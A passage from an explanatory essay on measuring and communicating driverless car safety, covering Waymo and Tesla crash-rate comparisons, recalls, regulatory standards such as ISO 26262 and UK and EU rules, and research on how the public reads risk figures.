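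*City Journal* then tried to correct the comparison by assuming that for-hire cars had the same ratio as the rest of the city. On that assumption, they would have had about 190 such crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about one eighth of theirs. This estimate is also unreliable, because the ratio is only an assumption and because New York's category is broader than Waymo's count, which includes only deaths and injuries that the police classed as incapacitating. Some of the 190 crashes would not meet that standard.

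The comparison of all injury crashes used far more data. In the report, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and New York's for-hire cars had 2.15, three times as many, even though New York's lower speed limits tend to reduce injuries. The for-hire cars had 15 fatal crashes in 1.75 billion miles and Waymo had two in 220 million. Both rates are about 0.9 per 100 million miles, so neither showed an advantage.

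The researchers have since retracted their safety comparison because of discrepancies in the data and definitions, according to an editor's note on *Gothamist*'s article. The retracted comparison is not evidence that Waymo is either worse or better than professional drivers at avoiding serious crashes. Nobody can settle the question until New York publishes injury data for its for-hire cars under the same definition.

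### Tesla's "10 times safer"

Tesla's best-known safety claim is about Full Self-Driving, software that steers, brakes and accelerates but still needs a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, called a car using it 10 times safer, and the chair of the board repeated the claim at a meeting that November. At the same meeting, chief executive Elon Musk showed a chart with a figure of 85 percent fewer crashes, which would make the car about seven times safer.

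Reuters examined Tesla's method in May 2026 and asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review it. The largest fault was that Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag opened for its own cars, but used crashes in which a vehicle was towed for the human benchmark, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters found that this mismatch alone inflated the result threefold, so "10 times safer" becomes a little over three times. The federal data that Tesla used also included airbag crashes, so it could have used the same measure for both.

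The benchmark was also too old, because Tesla compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many recent safety features. Some of the remaining advantage therefore comes from automatic braking and other equipment that any new car may have. Reuters does not estimate how much, so there is no corrected figure. Ten of the 11 researchers called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

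A crash rate for supervised driving measures the driver and the software together, so even a sound comparison would not show how safely the software drives alone. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when the software failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Because no crash followed, these failures do not raise the crash rate, which could be low even if the software would often crash without help.

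### Tesla's driverless taxis and the missing mileage

Tesla's taxi service in Austin provides a little more evidence. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, reports an analysis by the website Electrek. From June to November 2025, the taxis had nine reported collisions in 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000. Electrek estimated that human drivers have one every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes, and concluded that Tesla's taxis crash almost four times as often.

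Tesla's nine crashes are compatible with a long-run rate of 8 to 34 per million miles. Even the low end is above Electrek's estimate of 5 per million miles for human drivers, although that estimate may still miss some of the light contacts that companies have to report. Waymo's 2026 rate of about six per million miles is a better comparison because both companies report under federal rules. Tesla's rate was about three times as high, and its cars had safety monitors aboard who may have prevented other crashes. But this was the service's first half-year, and only two of the nine collisions came in the last two months.

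In late July 2026, Electrek put the distance Tesla's cars had driven without anyone supervising at 380,000 miles, about what Waymo drives in 16 hours. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none about a quarter of the time. Even a record with no injury crashes would therefore be very weak evidence of how Tesla's cars compare with human drivers.

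Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other companies. Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but without the company's mileage, that could be a good record or a terrible one. Teoh and colleagues had the same difficulty with Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes before it stopped running them in October 2023.

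IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that publishing mileage is voluntary. This can bias the public data, because a company with a poor record has less reason to publish. Waymo's results therefore don't show how safe driverless cars are in general. Teoh and colleagues recommend that federal rules require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate miles driven with a human supervisor from those driven without one.

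## What does a probability of no failure leave out?

Even if every company published its mileage, a single probability of failure would count a scraped bumper and a death as one failure each. It would also not show who was hurt, whether the car had been driving recklessly, or whether one fixable fault caused many of the failures.

### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and engineers often measure this as the average time between failures. A system is safe if it prevents accidents. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, explains the difference with an example from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, and so more reliable. But if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases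 gas when the pressure gets too high can prevent the explosion, even in a tank with thinner, less reliable walls.

Similarly, better sensors might let a car crash half as often while driving twice as fast. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so each crash would involve four times as much energy, and the total crash energy over a year would double.

Accidents also happen when every part works as specified, for example because two parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. Michelmore and colleagues' probabilistic safety accounts for such accidents because it covers the whole car and its surroundings. But it depends only on whether the car leaves the safe set, much as the tank's failure rate depends only on whether the tank bursts.

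### How much harm a failure does

Suppose two cars each crash on one journey in 50,000, so 99.998 percent of their journeys are crash-free. Over 50 million journeys, each car would crash about 1,000 times. The weights in the last column are also hypothetical and show how much each outcome matters compared with a damaged car.

| Outcome | Car A | Car B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 989 | 900 | 1 |
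| Serious injury | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Death | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Weighted total | 2,989 | 28,900 | |

Car B kills 20 times as many people and does almost ten times as much weighted harm, yet the two cars have the same probability of failure. Even if car A crashed five times as often as car B, it would do only about half as much harm. The general formula is

expected harm per journey = Σ *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

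where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* on one journey and *s*ᵢ is its weight. A plain probability of failure gives every outcome a weight of 1.

Probabilistic safety also leaves out what a car does after it has failed. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how the Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. If the safe set excludes collisions, the run was already a failure at the first contact, and the dragging made no difference to the score.

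### Who is hurt

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that automated vehicles must do less harm than human drivers, but that this is not enough. One of their main concerns is risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some group of people is in more danger than before.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and 7,522 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths tripled and nobody else died, the total would fall 44 percent, to about 22,600. The average risk would be much lower, but people who could not afford a robotaxi would be much more likely to die walking.

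This is a thought experiment, and Koopman offers no evidence that any fleet has had this effect. Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which includes injured pedestrians, is far below its human benchmark. But a combined rate can fall while the rate for one group rises, so only separate rates for each group can rule out a transfer of risk.

A company could also transfer risk on purpose by how it programs a car to behave when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen suggest a rule that the car may then try to reduce the harm, but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. A car about to hit a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even if that would probably save several passengers. They accept that the rule may sometimes lead to more deaths, but argue that nobody has agreed on a better one.

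### Dangerous driving without a crash

A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still driven dangerously. Courts also judge the act rather than the driver's average, and Koopman and Widen point out that saving 1000 lives does not excuse someone from one homicide.

Waymo's school bus recall shows how a crash rate can leave out such driving. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. According to the notice Waymo had to file with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August then changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Both features were reasonable separately,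 but together they caused a hazard, because the software sometimes classed a waiting car as being in the bus's way.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its crash rate. Waymo installed a correction in November, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

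The same article says schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Even if none of the 25 violations led to a collision, that would be weak evidence that passing a bus is harmless. By the failure-free formula, the chance of a collision on each pass could be as high as 11 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Human drivers break this rule too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a case in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board had decided on the December recall even after reviewing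 how often people do this.

### Faults that a good average conceals

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Chance alone could easily raise or lower a count of that size by 26. If a fault caused ten more injury crashes, all involving children near school buses, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and its margin below the human benchmark would shrink from 82 to 81 percent.

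Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots". They are a problem even when the average is good, because someone could often have removed them at a reasonable cost. Two recalls from 2026 are examples.

The first concerned flooded roads. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and it was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the notice in May. These restrictions make the fleet safer without improving how a car handles a flooded road.

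The second recall involved Zoox, which has a much smaller fleet. On 20 June an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with remote guidance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and lists two dangers, a crash and an obstruction to firefighters. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. One incident is almost useless for estimating a rate, but it was enough to identify the fault, and Zoox released new software within a month.

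Failures in construction zones have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, reports that Waymo's cars drove into these zones at speed on freeways because the software sometimes did not recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. After further incidents in November, California barred the cars from its freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one after a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

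Recall notices show that regulators treat a correctable fault as a safety problem regardless of the fleet's average safety. A recall does not show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Companies also write the notices themselves, and a company that looks hard for faults may file more of them.

### Four definitions of safe enough

Engineers, ethicists and lawmakers have proposed several standards for deciding when a car is safe enough, and each can leave out a danger that another covers.

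| Standard | What it requires | A fleet that might pass and still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No hazard with a risk that society would judge unacceptable | One that drives like an average 18-year-old, with no single fault to correct |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm overall than human driving | One that moves risk from passengers to pedestrians |
| At least as good as the system replaced | No more harm than the earlier vehicles or service | One that replaces something very unsafe |
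| Careful and competent driver | Driving at least as safe as such a person's | One whose cars all stop at once in a power cut |

ISO 26262, an international standard for the electronics in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It covers harm from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design or sensors are inadequate. Koopman and Widen explain that manufacturers usually assess hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the total risk. A fleet of cars that drive like 18-year-olds could therefore pass. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends calculating the total.

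Positive risk balance is the standard closest to a crash rate. It comes from a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justified only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

Whether a car is at least as good as what it replaces depends on which car it is compared with. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy", in which one safety feature hides the harm done by another. They cite an estimate that turning on a driver-assistance feature raised a car's crash rate by 11 percent. Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 with a person driving. If switching on the automation adds 11 percent, the new car has about 89 crashes, which is 11 percent fewer than the average car but 11 percent more than the same car with a person driving.

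The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, a car that crashed 30 percent less often than the average would have a positive risk balance but would not meet the careful-driver standard.

This standard also suits the investigation of single crashes. In an example Koopman and Widen base on a real robotaxi crash, a driverless car turns across the path of a speeding car because its software predicts that the other car will turn off the road. When the other car keeps coming, the driverless car stops in its lane and the two collide. The speeding driver may bear most of the legal blame, but a careful driver would have waited. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies' cars to do better than human drivers both on crashes the cars cause and on all crashes.

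### What the rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these standards. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The Act gives no numbers. It separates driving safely from driving legally, and a vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Passing a school bus would count against a car under such a rule even if nobody was hurt.

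EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires freedom from unreasonable risk. It gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for comparable transport, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At 25 miles an hour, the limit is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the US human rate. Showing this with 95 percent confidence through road testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour.

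Many countries adopt the United Nations' vehicle rules. One of these, Regulation 157, forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To determine what is preventable when another car cuts in, its guidance uses a model of an attentive human driver with a set reaction time and braking force. This lets engineers test the careful-driver standard, though only in a narrow set of situations. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving, which combines tests with audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after approval.

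The United States has no approval stage for new cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet a set of federal tests, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. This explains how Waymo can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have to recall its whole fleet.

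### The case for early deployment

Keeping driverless cars off the road after they become safer than people on average can lead to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's report on test mileage, and David Groves modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10 percent safer than people, compared with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more. Cars that are slightly safer than people start preventing deaths as soon as they are in use, and experience on the road can help developers improve them.

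If driverless cars did a quarter of all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for a car that is 90 percent safer would then lead to 10,000 more deaths, assuming the better car would arrive on the same date either way.

The result could change if early crashes turned the public or regulators against the technology and delayed the better car. Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is. The better car would prevent 9,000 deaths a year, so each year of delay would mean 8,000 more deaths than if it were in use. A two-year delay would mean 16,000 more deaths, which is more than the early policy had prevented.

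In practice, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, according to the formula in RAND's earlier report. A regulator following the early policy would therefore have to rely on injury crashes, simulation and engineering judgement, and a car that seemed 10 percent safer than human drivers might be more dangerous. Koopman and Widen add that this would put people on the road today at risk for the benefit of people in the future, which they consider ethically controversial.

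These objections are weaker for a fleet with a record like Waymo's, because its advantage in injury crashes is much larger than 10 percent. Delaying such a fleet for a long time would probably lead to more deaths.

### What a richer measure could include

Several of these omissions can be fixed while still using probability. A company can account for severity by reporting expected harm or, as Waymo does, by publishing a separate rate for each kind of injury. Separate rates for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists would show whether risk has shifted from one group to another. The definition of failure can also include traffic offences. If the safe set excludes every state in which the car is passing a loading school bus, each violation lowers the car's probabilistic safety, whether or not a child is there.

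A more detailed measure can also account for failures that happen close together. Koopman and Widen point out that a bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A hundred crashes spread over a year and a hundred in one afternoon give the same annual rate, but the second would overwhelm a city's hospitals. The probability of more than 20 crashes in a day, for example, would distinguish the two cases.

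A per-mile safety figure leaves out changes in how far people travel. If driverless cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths per mile but were cheap enough to make people travel 30 percent farther by car, road deaths would rise by 4 percent. Koopman therefore prefers to measure deaths per head of population in the long run. That figure would include the harm from extra trips but not their value to the people who take them.

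Splitting the figures by group leaves less evidence for each group. Pedestrian deaths come to about 0.23 per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the failure-free test for these deaths alone would take 1.3 billion miles, nearly five times the distance needed for all deaths. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a car was exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a regulator tested each group separately at the 95 percent level, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one group appeared worse off.

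Some objections would remain even with perfect data. A probability leaves out any hazard missing from its model, and an average can't show whether a company was negligent in a particular crash. Koopman also rejects combining all the safety concerns into one weighted score, because a large gain for one group could then outweigh a loss for another. He would set a minimum standard for each concern and require a car to meet them all, with no credit for exceeding any of them. Each standard could still be a probability, so his objection is to adding the figures together.

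One moral argument for the unweighted rate is that it counts every victim equally. Giving a pedestrian's death twice the weight of a passenger's treats the passenger's death as half as important. Separate minimum standards avoid that, but they can forbid a change that would save lives overall. In Koopman's example of tripled pedestrian deaths, keeping the robotaxis off the road would mean about 17,400 more deaths a year. Koopman accepts that meeting all the standards might save fewer lives at first. People who agree on every number could still disagree about whether that is acceptable. Someone who thinks only the total matters will reject it, while someone who thinks pedestrians should not have to bear more risk for other people's benefit may accept it.

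## How do people read safety figures, and what should such a figure say?

People can react differently to the same risk depending on whether they see it per trip or over a lifetime. In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argued that the risk on any one trip was too small to worry drivers. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip without a belt also reinforced the habit of not wearing one.

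The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over that many trips, the risk of a fatal accident is about 1 percent and the risk of a disabling injury is about 33 percent. These figures come from the same formula that turns a 99 percent chance of no failure per journey into a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over 100 journeys.

The researchers tested both ways of presenting the risk on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through an advertisement in a university newspaper. Of the 41 who saw the per-trip figures, 10 percent expected to change their seat belt use. Of the 38 who saw the lifetime figures, 39 percent expected to wear belts more. In the per-trip group, 54 percent supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 78 percent in the lifetime group.

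These differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but the numbers may not have caused them. The per-trip group also read that wearing a belt "is just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it "is quite important", so the study can't separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the advice. It also recorded what people expected to do rather than what they did.

An earlier experiment by the same group gives some independent support. People playing a farm management game could pay $500 to insure against any of several hazards, all with the same average loss. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980, but only 33 percent insured against a one-in-500 chance of losing $247,500 and, with it, the farm. Many people seem to ignore a risk once its probability looks small enough, even if the outcome would be ruinous.

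### Later tests of lifetime figures

*Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (Schwalm and Slovic, 1982) reports a larger test for the US road safety agency. The researchers divided 285 people aged 18 to 23 into eight groups. Five groups saw or heard a message that one person in three would suffer a serious injury in a lifetime of driving. The others got a film of crash survivors praising seat belts, a film about drunk driving, or no message. A parking attendant secretly noted who was wearing a seat belt that day and a month later.

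| Group | Net share who said they wore belts more often a month later |
|---|---|
| Lifetime risk, one session | +15% |
| Lifetime risk, repeated by telephone for a month | +28% |
| Film about drunk driving | +14% |
| Film of crash survivors | +6% |
| No message | −2% |

(The net share is the percentage who reported an increase minus the percentage who reported a decrease.) One session about lifetime risk did no better than a film that never mentioned seat belts. The attendant's notes showed belt use rising from 14.4 to 28.5 percent overall, but the largest rise, from 5.9 to 30.3 percent, was in the group with no message. Schwalm and Slovic suspected that some people had realised what the attendant was doing. Support for seat belt laws did not consistently rise either, so the gap between 54 and 78 percent in the first study may have come from the arguments.

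More recent research on insurance and similar decisions is more favourable. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) studied the effect of adding up a small risk over a longer period. For example, a 1 percent chance of a flood each year becomes 26 percent over 30 years. In six experiments with money at stake, the effect was just as large when people learned about the risk from experience. This partly answers Slovic and colleagues' concern that a long run of safe trips would wear the effect away. But longer periods made people less sensitive to the size of the probability.

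A difference in safety between cars can be easier to see in lifetime figures than in per-ride figures. Suppose someone takes 40,000 rides of 5 miles each. At Waymo's injury crash rate, their chance of being in at least one such crash is about 13 percent, compared with 53 percent at the rate in Waymo's human benchmark. The percentage of rides without an injury crash is almost the same at both rates. The lifetime figures assume that the rates never change, and they include crashes that injure only people outside the car.

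The period can also be chosen to persuade. A company can reassure people by quoting the risk per ride, and a campaigner can alarm them by quoting the risk over a lifetime. If long periods make people less sensitive to the size of a risk, the 13 percent might worry them almost as much as the 53 percent. Giving the figure for human drivers over the same period at least makes the difference easy to see.

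### How safe people want a driverless car to be

Even people who understand a safety figure may want a machine to be much safer than a person. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 percent would accept a driverless car that was 10 percent safer.

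One possible reason is that people overrate their own driving. The survey also asked respondents what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. To someone who believes that, a car that avoids half of the average driver's accidents would seem less safe than their own driving. People who rated their own driving more highly did demand more safety from the car.

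An answer of 66 percent could be correct, because most people are safer than average if a minority of bad drivers cause most accidents. But only half of drivers can rank in the safer half, so Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 Americans where they ranked among all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers.

In an experiment with 1,925 people, researchers told half of them that most people overrate themselves. This lowered people's average ranking of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety they demanded from a human driver, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded from a driverless car. Overconfidence is therefore associated with high safety demands but may not cause them. Something about the machine itself also seems to matter, because on average people wanted a driverless car to be safer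 than 79 percent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 percent.

Surveys in Asia also found that people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people in China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked which were acceptable. About half judged the risks of human driving, and the rest judged those of driverless cars. The risk of death from driverless cars had to be four to five times lower than that from human driving for the same share of people to accept it.

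In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, so the level of safety people demand depends on the kind of failure. The ratio comes from comparing two groups, and no respondent asked for a car five times as safe. Stated limits can also be far stricter than the risks people live with. For example, the risk of human driving that half of the Koreans accepted was an eighth of the real one.

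The researchers also asked Korean students to rate their willingness to ride on a scale from 1 to 10. A human taxi driver of average safety scored 6.1, and an equally safe driverless taxi scored 4.6. When a separate group read that the driverless taxi was five times as safe, it scored 5.6, not significantly different from the human driver's score. The students still felt more fear and dread about the safer driverless taxi than about the human driver. Most of the students were in their early twenties, so older people might be harder to convince.

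### Do these demands predict what people do?

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is less than a fifth of its human benchmark, low enough to meet what people in both countries demand on injuries. Yet in a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans by Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 53 percent were unwilling to use robotaxis. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that trust stayed limited even when the poll asked people to imagine completely safe cars. Waymo still gives half a million rides a week, so a large minority of willing riders can support a big service.

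Some resistance to driverless cars comes from concern about jobs, which a better crash rate can't address. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a national survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, and about 85 percent expected driverless cars to put drivers out of work.

Familiarity with driverless cars may reduce worry about them. In the March poll, according to InsideEVs, 56 percent of women in areas with Waymo service worried more about the safety of driverless cars than about harassment or assault by human drivers. Elsewhere, 69 percent of women were more concerned about driverless cars than about human drivers. But the areas differ in other ways, so the service may not explain the gap.

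Reminding people how badly humans drive may not do much to increase support for autonomous vehicles. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a national Pew Research Center survey. People who were more worried about drivers in their area were slightly more favourable to AI driving, other things being equal. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which almost cancelled the effect. This is a correlation, so it can't show how people would react to seeing a human crash rate beside an autonomous car's.

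There is little direct evidence on how best to present crash statistics for driverless cars. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) comes close. It describes a laboratory experiment whose materials gave crashes per million miles and injuries per crash. Participants rated their trust, perceived risk and emotions after each of two videos of real driverless driving. But the experiment examined what affects trust, and people may trust a figure without understanding it.

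### Judging one crash at a time

Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that crash rates will not decide public opinion. When a serious crash makes the news, readers will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. If they think they would have, the company loses public support and gets no credit for the crashes its cars prevented.

Koopman's main example is the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Even an alert driver could not have reacted fast enough to stop before hitting her, but no reasonable driver would have started moving again with her under the car. Koopman expects people to find the dragging hardest to forgive. In his most extreme thought experiment, driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 result from horrific mistakes that no human would make. He thinks even that record might not satisfy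 the public.

Some research supports this account. The effect occurs even when people are not judging their own skill. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023) examined crashes that were not the driverless car's fault. People imagined a person in control, assumed that this person would have avoided the crash, and held the car's maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. Professional training does not remove this double standard. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same accident.

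Single crashes also seem to affect opinion. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. Between the two polls, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. About 37,000 people died on US roads that year, but none of the other deaths got nearly as much attention.

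Statistics do matter to some extent, though. In the surveys by Shariff and colleagues, more people were willing to ride as the stated safety of the car rose, and the Korean students were about as willing to ride in a driverless taxi as in an ordinary one once the driverless taxi was five times as safe. But these people had only a number to go on, with no dramatic crash in the news. A fair test would show everyone the same crash and give different groups different safety records. Koopman himself allows that opinion might soften if driverless cars proved 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers in terms of deaths.

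People may react worse to a crash if the company had promised that its cars would save lives. Shariff and colleagues describe analogous research on "betrayal aversion", the special dislike of harm from something meant to protect. People preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself.

### Relative and absolute figures

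"95 percent fewer serious crashes" is a relative figure because it compares one risk with another, while "0.01 serious crashes per million miles" is an absolute figure. Either can mislead readers when it appears alone.

A relative figure doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes amounts to about 840 fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles, while its larger 95 percent reduction in serious crashes amounts to only about 55 fewer. Relative figures can also exaggerate a danger. A newspaper could truthfully call a car twice as deadly if a fault raised the risk of death from one in 10 million journeys to two in 10 million.

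The wording can be confusing too. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues explained "50 percent safer" as a fall in the lifetime risk of death from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200, which is half the risk. They explained "10 percent safer" as a fall to 1 in 660, but a 10 percent lower risk would be 1 in 667. The figure of 660 is 600 multiplied by 1.1, and the same method would make "50 percent safer" only 1 in 900. The researchers also suspected that many people in their first survey had mistaken the percentage of accidents avoided for a ranking among drivers.

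According to Shariff and colleagues, the promise that driverless cars will prevent 94 percent of road deaths is based on the share of deaths in which human error was the immediate cause. Its deeper fault is the assumption that removing the driver would prevent all of these deaths and that the new cars would cause no new kinds of fatal crash.

An absolute figure gives the reader no standard for judging it. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* notes that 42,795 people died on US roads in 2022 over about 3.2 trillion miles, or one death per 75 million miles, and concludes that people are remarkably safe drivers. Someone who wanted to replace human drivers could instead cite the 42,795 deaths to argue that they are unsafe.

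Almost any car looks safe when its risk is given per mile. One that killed people at five times the rate of human drivers would cause a death every 15 million miles, which is about 1,100 years of driving for the average American. The danger becomes clear only next to the figure for human drivers. Giving both risks as absolute figures for the same distance lets readers see the size of each and compare them.

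### A complete safety statement

Suppose a company has announced that 99 percent of its journeys are safe. A complete version might read as follows, with every number invented:

> From January to June, our cars made 4 million journeys in Phoenix and drove 20 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They drove on surface streets by day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. A car needed remote help on 40,000 journeys, or 1 percent. Our cars were in 16 crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. One caused a serious injury and none caused a death. That is 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of 0.46 to 1.3. Human drivers on the same streets have about 2.0, which would mean 40 crashes over the same distance. We have had too few serious crashes to compare their rate with that of human drivers. Our current software, version 7, drove 7 million of these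 miles and had 5 of the 16 crashes.

The original 99 percent turns out to have counted requests for help. Each part of the longer statement prevents a particular mistake.

| Part | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| Event counted | One journey in 100 ends in a crash |
| Severity | All 16 injuries were minor |
| Exposure | Sixteen crashes must be a bad record |
| Operating conditions | The rate also applies on freeways and in storms |
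| Software version | All 20 million miles tested the current software |
| Number of events | The rate comes from hundreds of crashes |
| Interval | The long-run rate is exactly 0.8 |
| Comparison | Any rate below 1 is good |

The cars had 60 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If the human rate is exact, the interval for the long-run reduction is 35 to 77 percent. The evidence for version 7 alone is weaker. Its rate is 0.7, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.7, though even the top of that interval is below the human rate.

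The absence of deaths is much less informative. By the failure-free formula, a fleet with no deaths in 20 million miles could still have a long-run rate of up to 15 deaths per 100 million miles, more than ten times the national human rate. Advertising "zero deaths" after so short a distance would therefore mislead almost everyone, even though the claim would be true.

### A version short enough to read

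One objection is that few people would read all this. Koopman doubts that a general audience will sit through an explanation of confidence intervals, and Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that people often struggle with very small numbers. Someone booking a taxi might read only the 1 percent figure.

The same invented record fits into three sentences:

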